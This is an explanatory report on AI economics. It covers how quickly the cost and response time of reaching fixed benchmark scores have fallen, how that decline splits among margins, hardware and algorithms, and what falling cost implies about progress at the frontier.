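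Other quality-adjusted indices also show much slower declines than the fixed-score estimates. Zhang and colleagues' hedonic index falls by 71% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. It holds constant each model's capability, speed, context window (how much text the model can take in at once), and whether it is a reasoning model or open-weight. Their matched-model index falls by 14% a year if every model counts equally. If models are weighted by tokens sold, the index rises by about 11% a year, because two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, launched at promotional prices that later rose.

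The OECD has published a quality-adjusted index that also covers models for media other than text. Zhu reports that the index fell by about 80% from March 2023 to January 2025, or about 58% a year.

| Estimate | Period | Fall per year | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% | 1.07x |
| Zhu, hedonic | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% | 1.7x |
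| OECD | March 2023 to January 2025 | 58% | 2.4x |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | February 2024 to October 2026 | 71% | 3.4x |
| Roodman, fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 92% | 13x |

Zhang and colleagues probably get a faster decline than Zhu because they weight models by use. Buyers move to models that offer more for the money, so overpriced models count for less. When Zhu tried such weights on 56 models in 2025, the estimated rate of decline rose from 1.94 to 3.07 log points a year, or from 7x to about 21x. The weighted rate is above the fixed-score average, but it comes from one year on one marketplace, with an interval from 5x to 58x. Zhang and colleagues' data also start earlier, but this is a less likely explanation because Zhu's index falls more slowly when it starts in 2024.

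Three differences separate the indices from the 13x estimate. The first is that the indices average over the whole market, while the fixed-score cost tracks only the cheapest model that reaches the score. In the four-model example, this alone turned a 75% fall into a 34% fall, but it has little effect in Zhu's data. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest token price fell by 0.46 log points a year, or 1.6x. Among those above the 75th percentile, it fell by 0.84 log points a year, or 2.3x.

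The periods also differ, and Zhu's includes the seven months of 2026 in which the index did not fall. A gap remains without those months, because the index fell at a rate of only about 2.4x a year in 2025.

When newer models need less reasoning to reach an old score, the cost per question falls faster than the price per token. Roodman and Emberson's method includes this saving, which an index of token prices leaves out. If the lowest token prices fell 2.3x a year and costs per question fell 13x, the number of tokens needed for a given score would have to fall almost sixfold a year.

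Shorter reasoning alone probably doesn't account for a sixfold fall, because Roodman and Emberson's average includes scores that models had only just reached, and those get cheaper fastest. Zhu's two capability levels, by contrast, stay fixed at where they were in January 2025. The cost of performance first reached two years earlier falls 4.7x a year by Roodman and Bye's figures, and a twofold yearly fall in tokens would be enough to reconcile that with 2.3x.

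Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which would include such savings, but the data don't establish a decline. Two versions of the index rise, by 0.31 and 0.79 log points a year, and the third falls by 0.48, but all three intervals include zero. Zhu has therefore withdrawn the per-task result reported in the paper's first version.

The main difficulty is that Artificial Analysis counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that at some point had the lowest cost in Roodman and Emberson's study. For both reasons, the data can't confirm or refute the 13x estimate. Zhu concludes that a proper test would need token counts for every month.

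## Price, computing cost and technical progress

The fixed-score cost is a price, the amount a buyer pays. It depends on what the seller spends on computing, which in turn depends on how many arithmetic operations the model needs to produce an answer. If *N* is the number of operations, *c* the seller's cost per operation and *m* the ratio of price to computing cost, the price of an answer is

*P* = *m* × *c* × *N*.

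Price is the product of the seller's mark-up, the cost per operation and the number of operations, so the annual reduction factors of these three quantities multiply too. Suppose a price falls from one cent to a tenth of a cent. Sellers may have halved their mark-up (2x), cheaper chips may have cut the cost per operation by a fifth (1.25x), and a new model may need a quarter of the operations (4x), for a total of 10x. A tenfold cut in the mark-up alone would produce the same fall in price.

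A model needs fewer operations when it gives shorter answers or does less work per token. One common design, the mixture of experts, reduces the work per token by splitting a model into parts and using only a few of them for each token. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold.

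The cost per operation depends on software as well as chips. To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. When software handles many customers' requests together, the chip reads the parameters once for the whole group, so it does more useful work per hour.

Price is the right measure for deciding whether a school or clinic can afford to use AI, regardless of why it fell. The number of operations matters more for studying technical progress or estimating how much work a developer could do with the chips it already owns. The distinction also matters for forecasts, because competition stops lowering the price once it reaches the seller's cost, whereas technical improvement may continue.

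### Gundlach and colleagues' decomposition

Sellers rarely publish their margins or computing costs, so Gundlach and colleagues infer them from prices. They first repeat their regression with only open-weight models. Any company can host such a model, and a host that charged far above its costs would lose customers to a cheaper one. Changes in margins should therefore explain little of the decline in open-weight prices. They then divide that decline by the annual improvement in hardware and attribute what remains to algorithms.

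The cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year among open-weight models on the price-performance frontier. If hardware costs fall by 30% a year, they account for a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves a factor of 3.2 a year for algorithmic progress.

The comparison with all frontier models, open and closed, gives a figure for margins:

| Annual reduction factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
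|---|---|---|
| All frontier models | 5.32x | 11.66x |
| Open-weight frontier models | 4.60x | 4.68x |
| First row ÷ second row (margins) | 1.15x | 2.49x |
| Hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Remainder (algorithms) | 3.22x | 3.28x |

The two benchmarks give similar estimates for the contribution of algorithms but different ones for margins. On a logarithmic scale, lower margins account for 9% of the total fall in price on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME. But sellers charge the same price per token for chemistry and mathematics questions, so a change in margins should affect both tests about equally. Some of the difference probably has another cause. For example, closed models may have improved faster at mathematics.

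"Algorithms" is also a broad label for the remainder. Gundlach and colleagues use it to include better training data and new model designs. The remainder also includes better hosting software, because the hardware figure covers only chips.

### Two meanings of 30%

The hardware figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. Gundlach and colleagues describe it as a finding that the cost of a fixed level of performance has dropped by 30% a year, but a 30% rise in performance per dollar lowers that cost by only 23% (1 − 1/1.3). For the cost to fall by 30%, performance per dollar would have to rise by 43%.

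Epoch AI's method note for the figure supports the first reading. According to the note, Epoch AI took the price of each leading chip, including its share of the server, adjusted for inflation, and calculated the improvement in performance per dollar. The right divisor is therefore 1.3, and the algorithmic factor for GPQA Diamond is 4.6/1.3, or 3.5x a year.

The correction is small compared with the statistical uncertainty. Gundlach and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for the 3.2x figure runs from 1.5x to 6.8x, without counting any uncertainty in the hardware figure. Over three years, 3.2x compounds to a 33-fold improvement and 3.5x to a 44-fold one, while the ends of the interval give less than fourfold and more than 300-fold.

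Newer data suggest that hardware improved faster than 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips that companies bought rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). With that figure, the algorithmic factor is 3.1x. But performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of Gundlach and colleagues' data come from the faster period. Dividing by 2 to match that period would give an algorithmic factor of 2.3x, but this probably overcorrects, since hosts keep running old chips alongside new ones.

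All these figures count a chip's peak operations per second, although memory and the links between chips often limit how fast it can serve a language model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (November 2026) took those limits into account and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6x. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents. If the same had been true in 2024 and 2025, the 3.1x attributed to algorithms would shrink to about 1.7x, and better chips would account for the rest.

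Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment by Saad-Falcon and colleagues in support of their estimate. It measured a 3.1x gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so it is about 1.8x a year, near the bottom of the estimate's interval.

### Do open-weight models sell near cost?

The argument from competition is reasonable, and companies that host open-weight models have no training costs to recover. Gundlach and colleagues also use the lowest market price for each model and exclude free offers, which they treat as promotions.

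Prices for the same open model vary a good deal between hosts. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues observed in an earlier post on the same question, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, that the companies that create open models often charge much more than other hosts. In a reply to a reader, they agreed that many hosts set prices with fast responses in mind, and hoped that using the cheapest host's price would reduce the problem.

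A constant mark-up would not affect the estimate, because prices would fall at the same rate whether a host always charged 50% above cost or exactly its cost. The estimate is wrong if mark-ups changed during the period. If hosts charged twice their costs in April 2024 and exactly their costs in November 2025, that change alone would lower prices by 1.55x a year, and algorithms would account for a decline of only 2.1x a year, not 3.2x.

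Competition increased around that time. Du estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026, and argues that in May 2024 competition replaced technology as the main driver of price cuts. That month, DeepSeek released a model at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of roughly GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5.

The evidence for such a turning point is weak. It rests on 60 prices, 16 of them from before the break. Du also searched for the date with the largest break and then tested that date as if it were the only candidate, which makes the result look more certain than it is. And a new, more efficient model lowers prices just as a price war does.

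The same ambiguity affects Du's account of reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 at $0.55, 96% less. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning had reflected market power, since nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. But the two prices alone don't rule out that R1 needed far less computation than o1, or that DeepSeek accepted a loss.

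Du also attributes about 104% of the fall in cost to productivity and −0.9% to chips. The productivity figure is a residual, the part of the fall that the measured inputs don't explain. If prices stand in for costs in this calculation, as they do elsewhere in the paper, lower profit margins count as productivity gains. In that case, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition drove the decline after May 2024.

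### Do open and closed models follow the same trend?

Gundlach and colleagues also assume that open-weight models improve at the same technical rate as closed ones. They point out that open models have trailed the leading models by a few months to a year. A constant lag would not change how fast costs fall, since the open-weight curve would be the same curve shifted to a later date. If the lag shrank, open-weight costs would fall faster than the underlying technology improved.

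A second problem is that the two groups reach different scores. In November 2025, open-weight models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the frontier on GPQA Diamond, and closed models made up most of the top. The cost of high scores fell much faster than the cost of low ones, so a sample with fewer high scores would show a slower decline even if margins had not changed. The regression adjusts for score but assumes that cost falls at the same rate at every score. Part of the 1.15x attributed to margins may therefore come from the mix of scores.

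The choice of models within the open-weight group matters even more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score fell by only 1.2x a year, and the hardware adjustment reduced that to 0.85x. This is probably because developers of the other models had aims other than low cost, rather than because algorithms got worse. The 3x figure describes progress among the most economical open-weight models, which is narrower than progress in algorithms generally.

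The earlier post by Gundlach and colleagues removed hardware gains in another way, by comparing old and new models at mid-2025 prices. All hosts had access to the same chips by then, so cheaper chips could not explain why a newer model cost less than an older one. The cheapest open models at a given score on MMLU-Pro became 7x to 28x cheaper per token for each year of release date, with an average of 11.8x. A regression on all models with middling scores gave about 3x to 4x. These per-token figures don't account for longer answers, which is one reason 11.8x is probably too high for a whole task.

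### Catching up with an earlier model

The fixed-score cost measures how cheaply a later model can match an earlier one. Researchers call the technical part of this "catch-up" progress. They distinguish it from frontier progress, which is the improvement in the best models that comes from better algorithms at a fixed computing budget.

One analyst measured catch-up progress directly for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, using the computation needed to train a model instead of the price of running it. For each score threshold on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, the analyst identified the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fitted a line to them. The computation needed fell by 16x a year at the median threshold, and by about 60x a year in an average that gave more weight to the thresholds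 the analyst trusted most. Earlier research on models from 2012 to 2023 found a fall of about 3x a year, but covered only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training.

The rate varied widely between scores. The training compute needed fell by about 30,000x a year at an index score of 45 and by about 2x at a score of 50. A critic argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were causing the result. The analyst repeated the calculation without those models and got 16x and 44x, and the critic withdrew the second objection.

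Another objection is that tuning and contamination may have raised later models' scores more than earlier ones'. Later models also reason at length, which moves computation from training to use. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B took about a tenth as much computation to train as the company's earlier Qwen2.5-72B and was more capable, but it was more expensive to run because it cost about the same per token and wrote many more tokens.

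The two sides ended up fairly close. The analyst estimated 20x a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, and treated falling running costs as weak evidence for lower rates. The critic agreed that 3x was too low. The analyst forecast that the training needed to reach one score would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

There may be no single rate of technical progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements work better the more computation a developer uses. In his hypothetical example, a mixture of experts makes a model 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Measurements on small, cheap models would then understate how much the same technique helps large ones.

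### Distillation

One reason catching up can be faster than leading is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a large one (the teacher). In the simplest version, the teacher answers many questions and the developer trains the student on the answers, often including the working. In another, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities show which other tokens would have been plausible, so the student learns more from each example than it would from ordinary text, which shows only the token that came next.

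The student can be much cheaper to run than the teacher, but someone has to train the teacher first. Suppose a teacher costs $100 million to train and ten cents per question to run, and a student costs $1 million to train and a tenth of a cent per question to run. If the student matches the teacher's score, the fixed-score cost falls 100-fold. This saves buyers money, but it does not mean that anyone could have reached the score for $1 million without the teacher, and the next student will need a better teacher.

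Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation may help explain why the cost of high scores falls so quickly. Researchers disagree on whether to count it as progress. Some exclude distilled models because they want to know how a model's ability depends on its own training. The analyst who measured catch-up progress included them because developers will normally have older models to learn from. Including them makes sense for predicting how soon a capability will become cheap, but it would mislead a developer with no access to a stronger model. Outsiders often can't tell which models are distilled.

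### Discounts and subsidies

Some price cuts involve no technical change. In September 2026, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, but both prices are due to double on 1 January, Forkast reported. If that model were the cheapest at some score, its launch would lower the fixed-score cost and the end of the offer would raise it again. If a one-year series ended during such a half-price offer, a true decline of 5x would appear as 10x. A method that discards price increases, such as Gundlach and colleagues', would keep the promotional price even after the offer ended.

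Other discounts affect only some kinds of work. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 that month, it cut the price of cache reads by 75%, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens, and left its basic rates at $10 and $50. A cache read reuses text the system has already processed, such as a long document that an agent consults at every step. Anthropic expected customers to save about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on some agents' tasks. The cost of running GPQA Diamond would hardly change, because its questions are short and separate.

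On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, cached text makes up a large part of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues had no record of past cache prices, so they applied current ones to every date. If cache prices had fallen, this method would make old runs look cheaper than they were, and the measured decline would leave out much of the price cut.

Investors' money may also hold prices down. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that AI companies sell at a loss with their investors' support, and that the curve would be much flatter if it included those losses. A subsidized price does understate the cost of production, but subsidies steepen the decline only while they grow as a share of costs. If companies always charged half their costs, prices would fall at the same rate as without a subsidy. For subsidies to produce a decline of 13x a year without technical progress, a company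 that began by covering its costs would have to charge less than 1% of them after two years. Subsidies could more easily explain a one-time twofold or threefold drop.

### Rising rents for chips

In 2026 the cost of computing rose for many hosts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that the hourly rent on a one-year contract for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rose 38%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Capacity available without a long contract had sold out. New chips offered more performance per dollar, but hosts that had to rent H100s paid more for the same computation.

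When hardware rents are rising, dividing the fall in price by an assumed hardware improvement understates the contribution of other causes. If a host's rents rise by 40% over a year in which its price per question falls fivefold, everything else must have reduced the price sevenfold. Assuming a steady 30% hardware improvement would attribute only a 3.8-fold reduction to the other causes. Higher rents may also have contributed to the pause in Zhu's index of token prices between January and July 2026, though the index can't show the cause.

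It is also uncertain which rental price to use. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This 29% gap is about as large as the annual improvement in performance per dollar that Rahman found.

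## Speed at a fixed score

Buyers pay for an answer in waiting time as well as money, and a cheaper answer can take longer to arrive. By analogy with the fixed-score cost, the time to a fixed score is the shortest average time per question in which any model on sale reaches the threshold. For a single model, the time per question is

*T* = *W* + *N*/*v*,

where *W* is the wait before the first token, *N* is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning, and *v* is the number it generates per second.

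The wait *W* consists of network delay, any queue for a free chip, and the time the model takes to read the prompt. Models read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so reading is quick unless the prompt is very long. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol took 1.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of 50,000 tokens and 17.4 seconds for one of 850,000. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, took 2.3 seconds for the shorter prompt and 15.1 for the longer one. On a GPQA question of a few hundred tokens, a reasoning model spends nearly all its time generating tokens.

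Agents, which carry out long tasks by calling other programs, also spend time waiting for those programs to run. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated how long Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would take on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office work such as building financial models. The model used about 139,000 tokens per task and generated 91 per second, which comes to 25.5 minutes. Running other programs added 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5 minutes.

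### Cheaper but slower

Suppose two models reach the same score and both wait one second before the first token:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per question | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Tokens per second | 50 | 40 |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Cost per question | $0.010 | $0.004 |
| Time per question | 21 seconds | 101 seconds |

If Model B came out a year after Model A, the cost of reaching the fixed score would have fallen 2.5-fold in that year, but a buyer who switched to the cheaper model would wait almost five times as long.

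A cheaper model can also be faster. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 56 on its Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 a score of 55. GPT-5.5 cost $0.99 and took 3.7 minutes per task, while Opus 4.8 cost $1.78 and took 6.4 minutes. The slowest model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which took 13.5 minutes because it used more tokens, although it comes from a smaller and cheaper line than Opus.

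Some models are sold at two speeds. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that gave the same answers 2.5 times as fast. The software developer Simon Willison noted that for long prompts the fast version would cost $225 per million output tokens, six times the ordinary version's $37.50.

### Why speed and price trade off

Hosts lower their costs by batching, which means generating tokens for many users at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how this affects speed. A chip reads the model's parameters only once for the whole batch, but it does the arithmetic separately for each user. If the two processes overlap, the time per token is

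max(*D*/*B*, *A* × *b*/*C*),

where *D* is the size of the parameters in bytes, *B* is the number of bytes the chip reads per second, *A* is the number of operations per token, *b* is the number of users in the batch, and *C* is the number of operations the chip does per second. Dividing this time by *b* gives the chip time each token uses, and therefore its cost.

A model with 8 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes. At its advertised speeds, an Nvidia H100 chip rented for $2 an hour reads the model in 4.8 milliseconds and does the arithmetic for one user in 0.016 milliseconds.

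| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 303 | 206 | $0.009 |
| 606 | 103 | $0.009 |

A larger batch lowers the cost without slowing anyone down, up to 303 users. Adding more users after that only slows everyone down. In this simple case, a host with enough customers has no reason to choose a batch size other than 303.

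The trade-off between speed and price appears with larger models and longer prompts. Hosts spread a large model over many chips, which exchange results at every layer. The amount of data they exchange grows with the batch, so a larger batch makes each token take longer even below the critical batch size. With long prompts, the chips also have to read stored data about each user's text for every new token, and users can't share that work. A host can speed up each user's answer by making the batch smaller, but each user then has to pay for a larger share of the chips.

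*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a measurement by Zhuang and colleagues, whose cost per token fell 2.6-fold when they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48. If the chips cost the same per hour, they must have produced 2.6 times as many tokens per hour. Six times as many requests shared those tokens, so each user received them at about 43% of the earlier speed.

Erdil's full model puts numbers on the choice for several well-known models, again on H100 chips at $2 an hour:

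| Model | Highest possible speed (tokens per second) | Speed a host would choose | Batch size at that speed | Cost per million tokens at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 107 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 61 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 116 | 247 | $1.10 |

The host's choice depends on how much customers value speed. Erdil assumes that a token's value is proportional to its speed raised to some power, and finds that a power of about 3 fits the speeds and prices on the market (the table uses 4). With a power of 3, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast is worth about 16 times as much, so Anthropic's fast version would be a bargain at six times the price. Any customer with a power above about 2 would find it worth buying. Since the ordinary version stayed on sale, Anthropic presumably expected many customers to have a lower power than that.

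### What the cheapest host's price leaves out

Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest host's price partly to control for the trade-off between price and speed. This keeps expensive, fast hosts out of the data, but it holds speed constant over time only if the cheapest host is about equally slow at every date. Their data don't include the speeds needed to check this.

If the cheapest host had gone from serving 8 requests at once to serving 48 over a year and passed on the saving, the price would have fallen 2.6-fold with no technical advance. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than half of the 5.3-fold annual decline on GPQA Diamond. The cost series can also miss improvements, since it would stay flat if a host tripled its speed at the same price.

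### Fewer tokens for the same accuracy

Models can also answer faster by using fewer tokens. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini at high reasoning effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for a similar score.

The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but the cost fell only about threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much. The example doesn't include GPT-5.2's speed, so the time saved is unknown. If GPT-5.2 generated as many tokens per second as the older model, it would have finished 8.6 times as fast. If it generated half as many per second, it would have finished 4.3 times as fast.

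Part of the saving probably comes from training. Epoch AI notes that developers can train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. But a more capable model may also do more computation per token, so counting tokens may overstate the efficiency gain. A token from a model with 400 billion active parameters takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as a token from one with 8 billion.

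Tokens also differ in length. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* counts tokens as each model's own tokenizer does. If one tokenizer cuts a page into 1,000 tokens and another cuts it into 1,200, and two models write that page in the same ten seconds, the second appears to be 20% faster. Dividing the number of tokens a model uses by its speed in tokens per second cancels out this difference. Time to a fixed score is therefore easier to compare across models than token count or speed.

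### How fast the time has fallen

Data on tokens per second are better than data on total time. Hill-Smith and Cameron (2025), the founders of Artificial Analysis, said in their talk *Trends Across the AI Frontier* that GPT-4 generated about 40 tokens per second in 2023. By mid-2025, buyers could get comparable performance at more than 300 tokens per second. That is at least a 7.5-fold gain in about two years, or somewhat under threefold a year. The cost of GPT-4-level performance fell more than a hundredfold over roughly the same period.

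Tokens per second can mislead in the same way as price per token, because a model that generates tokens quickly may still take longer to finish if it reasons at length. In the same talk, GPT-4.1 took a median of 4.7 seconds to complete an answer, while o4-mini with high reasoning effort took over 40. The two models had different scores, so this is not a comparison at fixed quality.

Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now charts the total time per task at several fixed levels of its Progress Index, a combined measure of general capability, alongside similar charts for cost and tokens per second. The time chart is the closest counterpart to the cost series, but it has no fitted annual rate, and there is no established figure for time comparable to the 13x a year for cost.

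Fitting a rate would take some care because Artificial Analysis estimates how long a benchmark run takes instead of timing it. It divides the tokens a model used by a speed it measured separately, usually on the developer's own service. It also changed its test prompts in March 2026 and its definition of speed in November, when it began to include the wait for the first token. A jump at either date may come from the change in method, not from the models.

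A more reliable series would need regular timed runs of the same questions, with the score, token count, price and host recorded each time. Old models would have to stay in the sample, because a host can speed up or slow down a model long after its release. Tasks that involve other programs would need a separate record of the time those programs take, which was about 12% of the total time on AA-Briefcase.

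### Limits on speed

Like cost, speed can keep improving after scores have reached their ceiling. GPT-4-level answers, for example, became several times faster to generate. But speed has less room to improve than cost and probably improves more slowly.

One reason is that an ordinary model's speed is roughly proportional to one over the square root of its number of parameters, as Erdil finds. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, this rule predicts 135 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion, close to what the fastest hosts on Nvidia chips achieved. If a developer matches an old score with a model one-sixteenth the size, the arithmetic per token falls 16-fold, but the speed only quadruples.

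Better chips increase speed less than one might expect. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed by about 25% at a fixed cost per token. Groq's chips read memory up to 24 times as fast as Nvidia's H100 but ran models only two to three times as fast as the best hosts using Nvidia chips. Much of the remaining delay comes from communication between chips, which faster memory doesn't speed up.

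Software can get around some of these limits. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The rule for rejecting tokens preserves the large model's output probabilities, so the score should not change. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed at the same cost.

Distance limits how short the total time can be. A signal often takes about a tenth of a second to reach a server and return, so for a customer with that delay, GPT-4.1's 4.7-second answer could become at most 47 times as fast. As of November 2026, the price of a GPQA answer near the top of the scale could still fall several thousandfold.

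Speed also depends on what a host decides to sell. A host with spare chips can quickly become faster by shrinking its batches. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids hosts to use smaller batches for its test requests than for ordinary customers, which implies that batch size affects the results. The fairest measure of technical progress in speed would therefore hold both the score and the price fixed, so that a new premium service isn't mistaken for a technical advance, or a cheap, crowded one for a step backwards.

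### When a lower price can't buy time

When tasks are independent, users can often make up for a slow model by paying to run more copies in parallel. Someone with a thousand separate questions can send them all at once and wait little longer than for one. Extra copies don't help when each step depends on the result of the last, as when a programming agent has to check whether its first change worked before choosing the second.

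Hill-Smith and Cameron give the example of an agent that makes 30 calls to a model, one after another. At ten seconds per call the job takes five minutes, and at one second per call it takes 30 seconds. Someone phoning a customer service line might accept the shorter wait but not the longer one, and cutting the price of each model call tenfold would not change that.

Such chains have become more common. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) estimates that reasoning models use roughly ten times as many tokens per request and that agents make roughly 20 times as many requests. If all those requests run in sequence, a task takes about 200 times as long as a single short answer at the same speed. Even with a 7.5-fold gain in tokens per second, it takes about 27 times as long.

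A correct answer can also become wrong by the time it arrives. *StreamDecisionBench* (2026) tests models on text that keeps changing. The model Astra, set to low reasoning effort, got 99.9% of decisions right without time pressure, but averaged 49.5% across faster and slower streams when its latest answer had to be right at each moment. Its median response took about 2.4 seconds. Another model, Jev, responded in 0.23 seconds and lost only 3.9 points.

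## What falling cost says about the frontier

The fixed-score cost is the cost of matching a score that some model has already reached. Frontier performance is the best score any model reaches, whatever the cost. Falling cost could stand in for frontier progress only if we could infer from it how much the best models had improved.

### When one number is enough

The two move together if a new model reaches every score at the same fraction of the old cost. If that fraction is 1/*k*, then for every score *s̄*

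new cost of *s̄* = old cost of *s̄* ÷ *k*.

On a graph with a logarithmic spending axis, the score curve shifts left without changing shape. A dollar now buys the score that *k* dollars bought before, so, as METR notes, the fall in cost fully describes the difference between the two models.

The invented costs per question below compare a uniform shift of this kind with a new model that has greater reach:

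| Score | Old model | New model, uniform shift | New model, greater reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| 60% | $0.40 | $0.04 | $0.10 |
| 70% | $2.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 80% | $20.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 90% | impossible | impossible | $3.00 |

At a fixed score of 70%, the cost falls tenfold with both new models. But for the model with greater reach, the factor ranges from 2 at a score of 50% to 40 at a score of 80%, and at 90% there is no old cost to compare with.

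A uniform shift of the curve lowers the cost of every score by the same factor but doesn't raise the highest score attainable. If that score was 80% at $20 per question, it might now cost $2, but no budget will buy 90%. If all progress took this form, no model could do anything that its predecessor couldn't have done with more money.

Curves of performance against token budget can also cross. Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, points to a METR chart on which OpenAI's o1 does better on a small token budget than its successors o3 and GPT-5. The newer models would therefore look worse than o1 if they were compared by the number of tokens needed to reach a low enough score.

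### What newer models add

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured whole score curves for successive models. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three generations each from OpenAI and Anthropic. All six used the same software on the same tasks, drawn from five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts per task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right. Budgets ran from 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the defaults, and a model could keep submitting new answers.

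The larger budgets helped on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
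| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

These gains give a rough idea of how cheaper tokens affect scores at the frontier. If tokens fell to a tenth of their price and nothing else changed, the same budget would buy ten times as many, which would raise a FrontierMath score by about 12 points. On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens added only a third of a point. The same fall in cost can therefore raise the best score considerably or barely change it, depending on the benchmark.

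The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. But the curves differed between generations as we would expect if the later models had greater reach. The two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

McFadyen and colleagues then split the gains from one model generation to the next into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. They did this for the five benchmarks and for a set of 71 cybersecurity puzzles on which AISI had already tested ten models.

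Reach grew on all six benchmarks, and on most it grew more for hard tasks than easy ones. Reliability improved on all but HealthBench. Newer models used fewer tokens on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the gains came mainly from reach and reliability.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so they could look less efficient than they are. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis on tasks that every model could solve, and got much the same result.

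The split is not entirely clean, however. A gain in reliability also lowers the cost-of-pass, since a model that succeeds twice as often needs half as many attempts. A task that counts as out of reach may also just be expensive. A model that succeeds once in twenty attempts has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice in five, so it would almost always count as unable to do the task. Yet a user could still get a solution for the price of about twenty attempts.

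The main comparison also included only flagship models. The cost of reaching an old score usually falls because a small, cheap model reaches that score, and the study included no such models. The study is good evidence that successive flagships differ by more than a uniform shift, but it doesn't measure how fast old scores get cheaper across the market.

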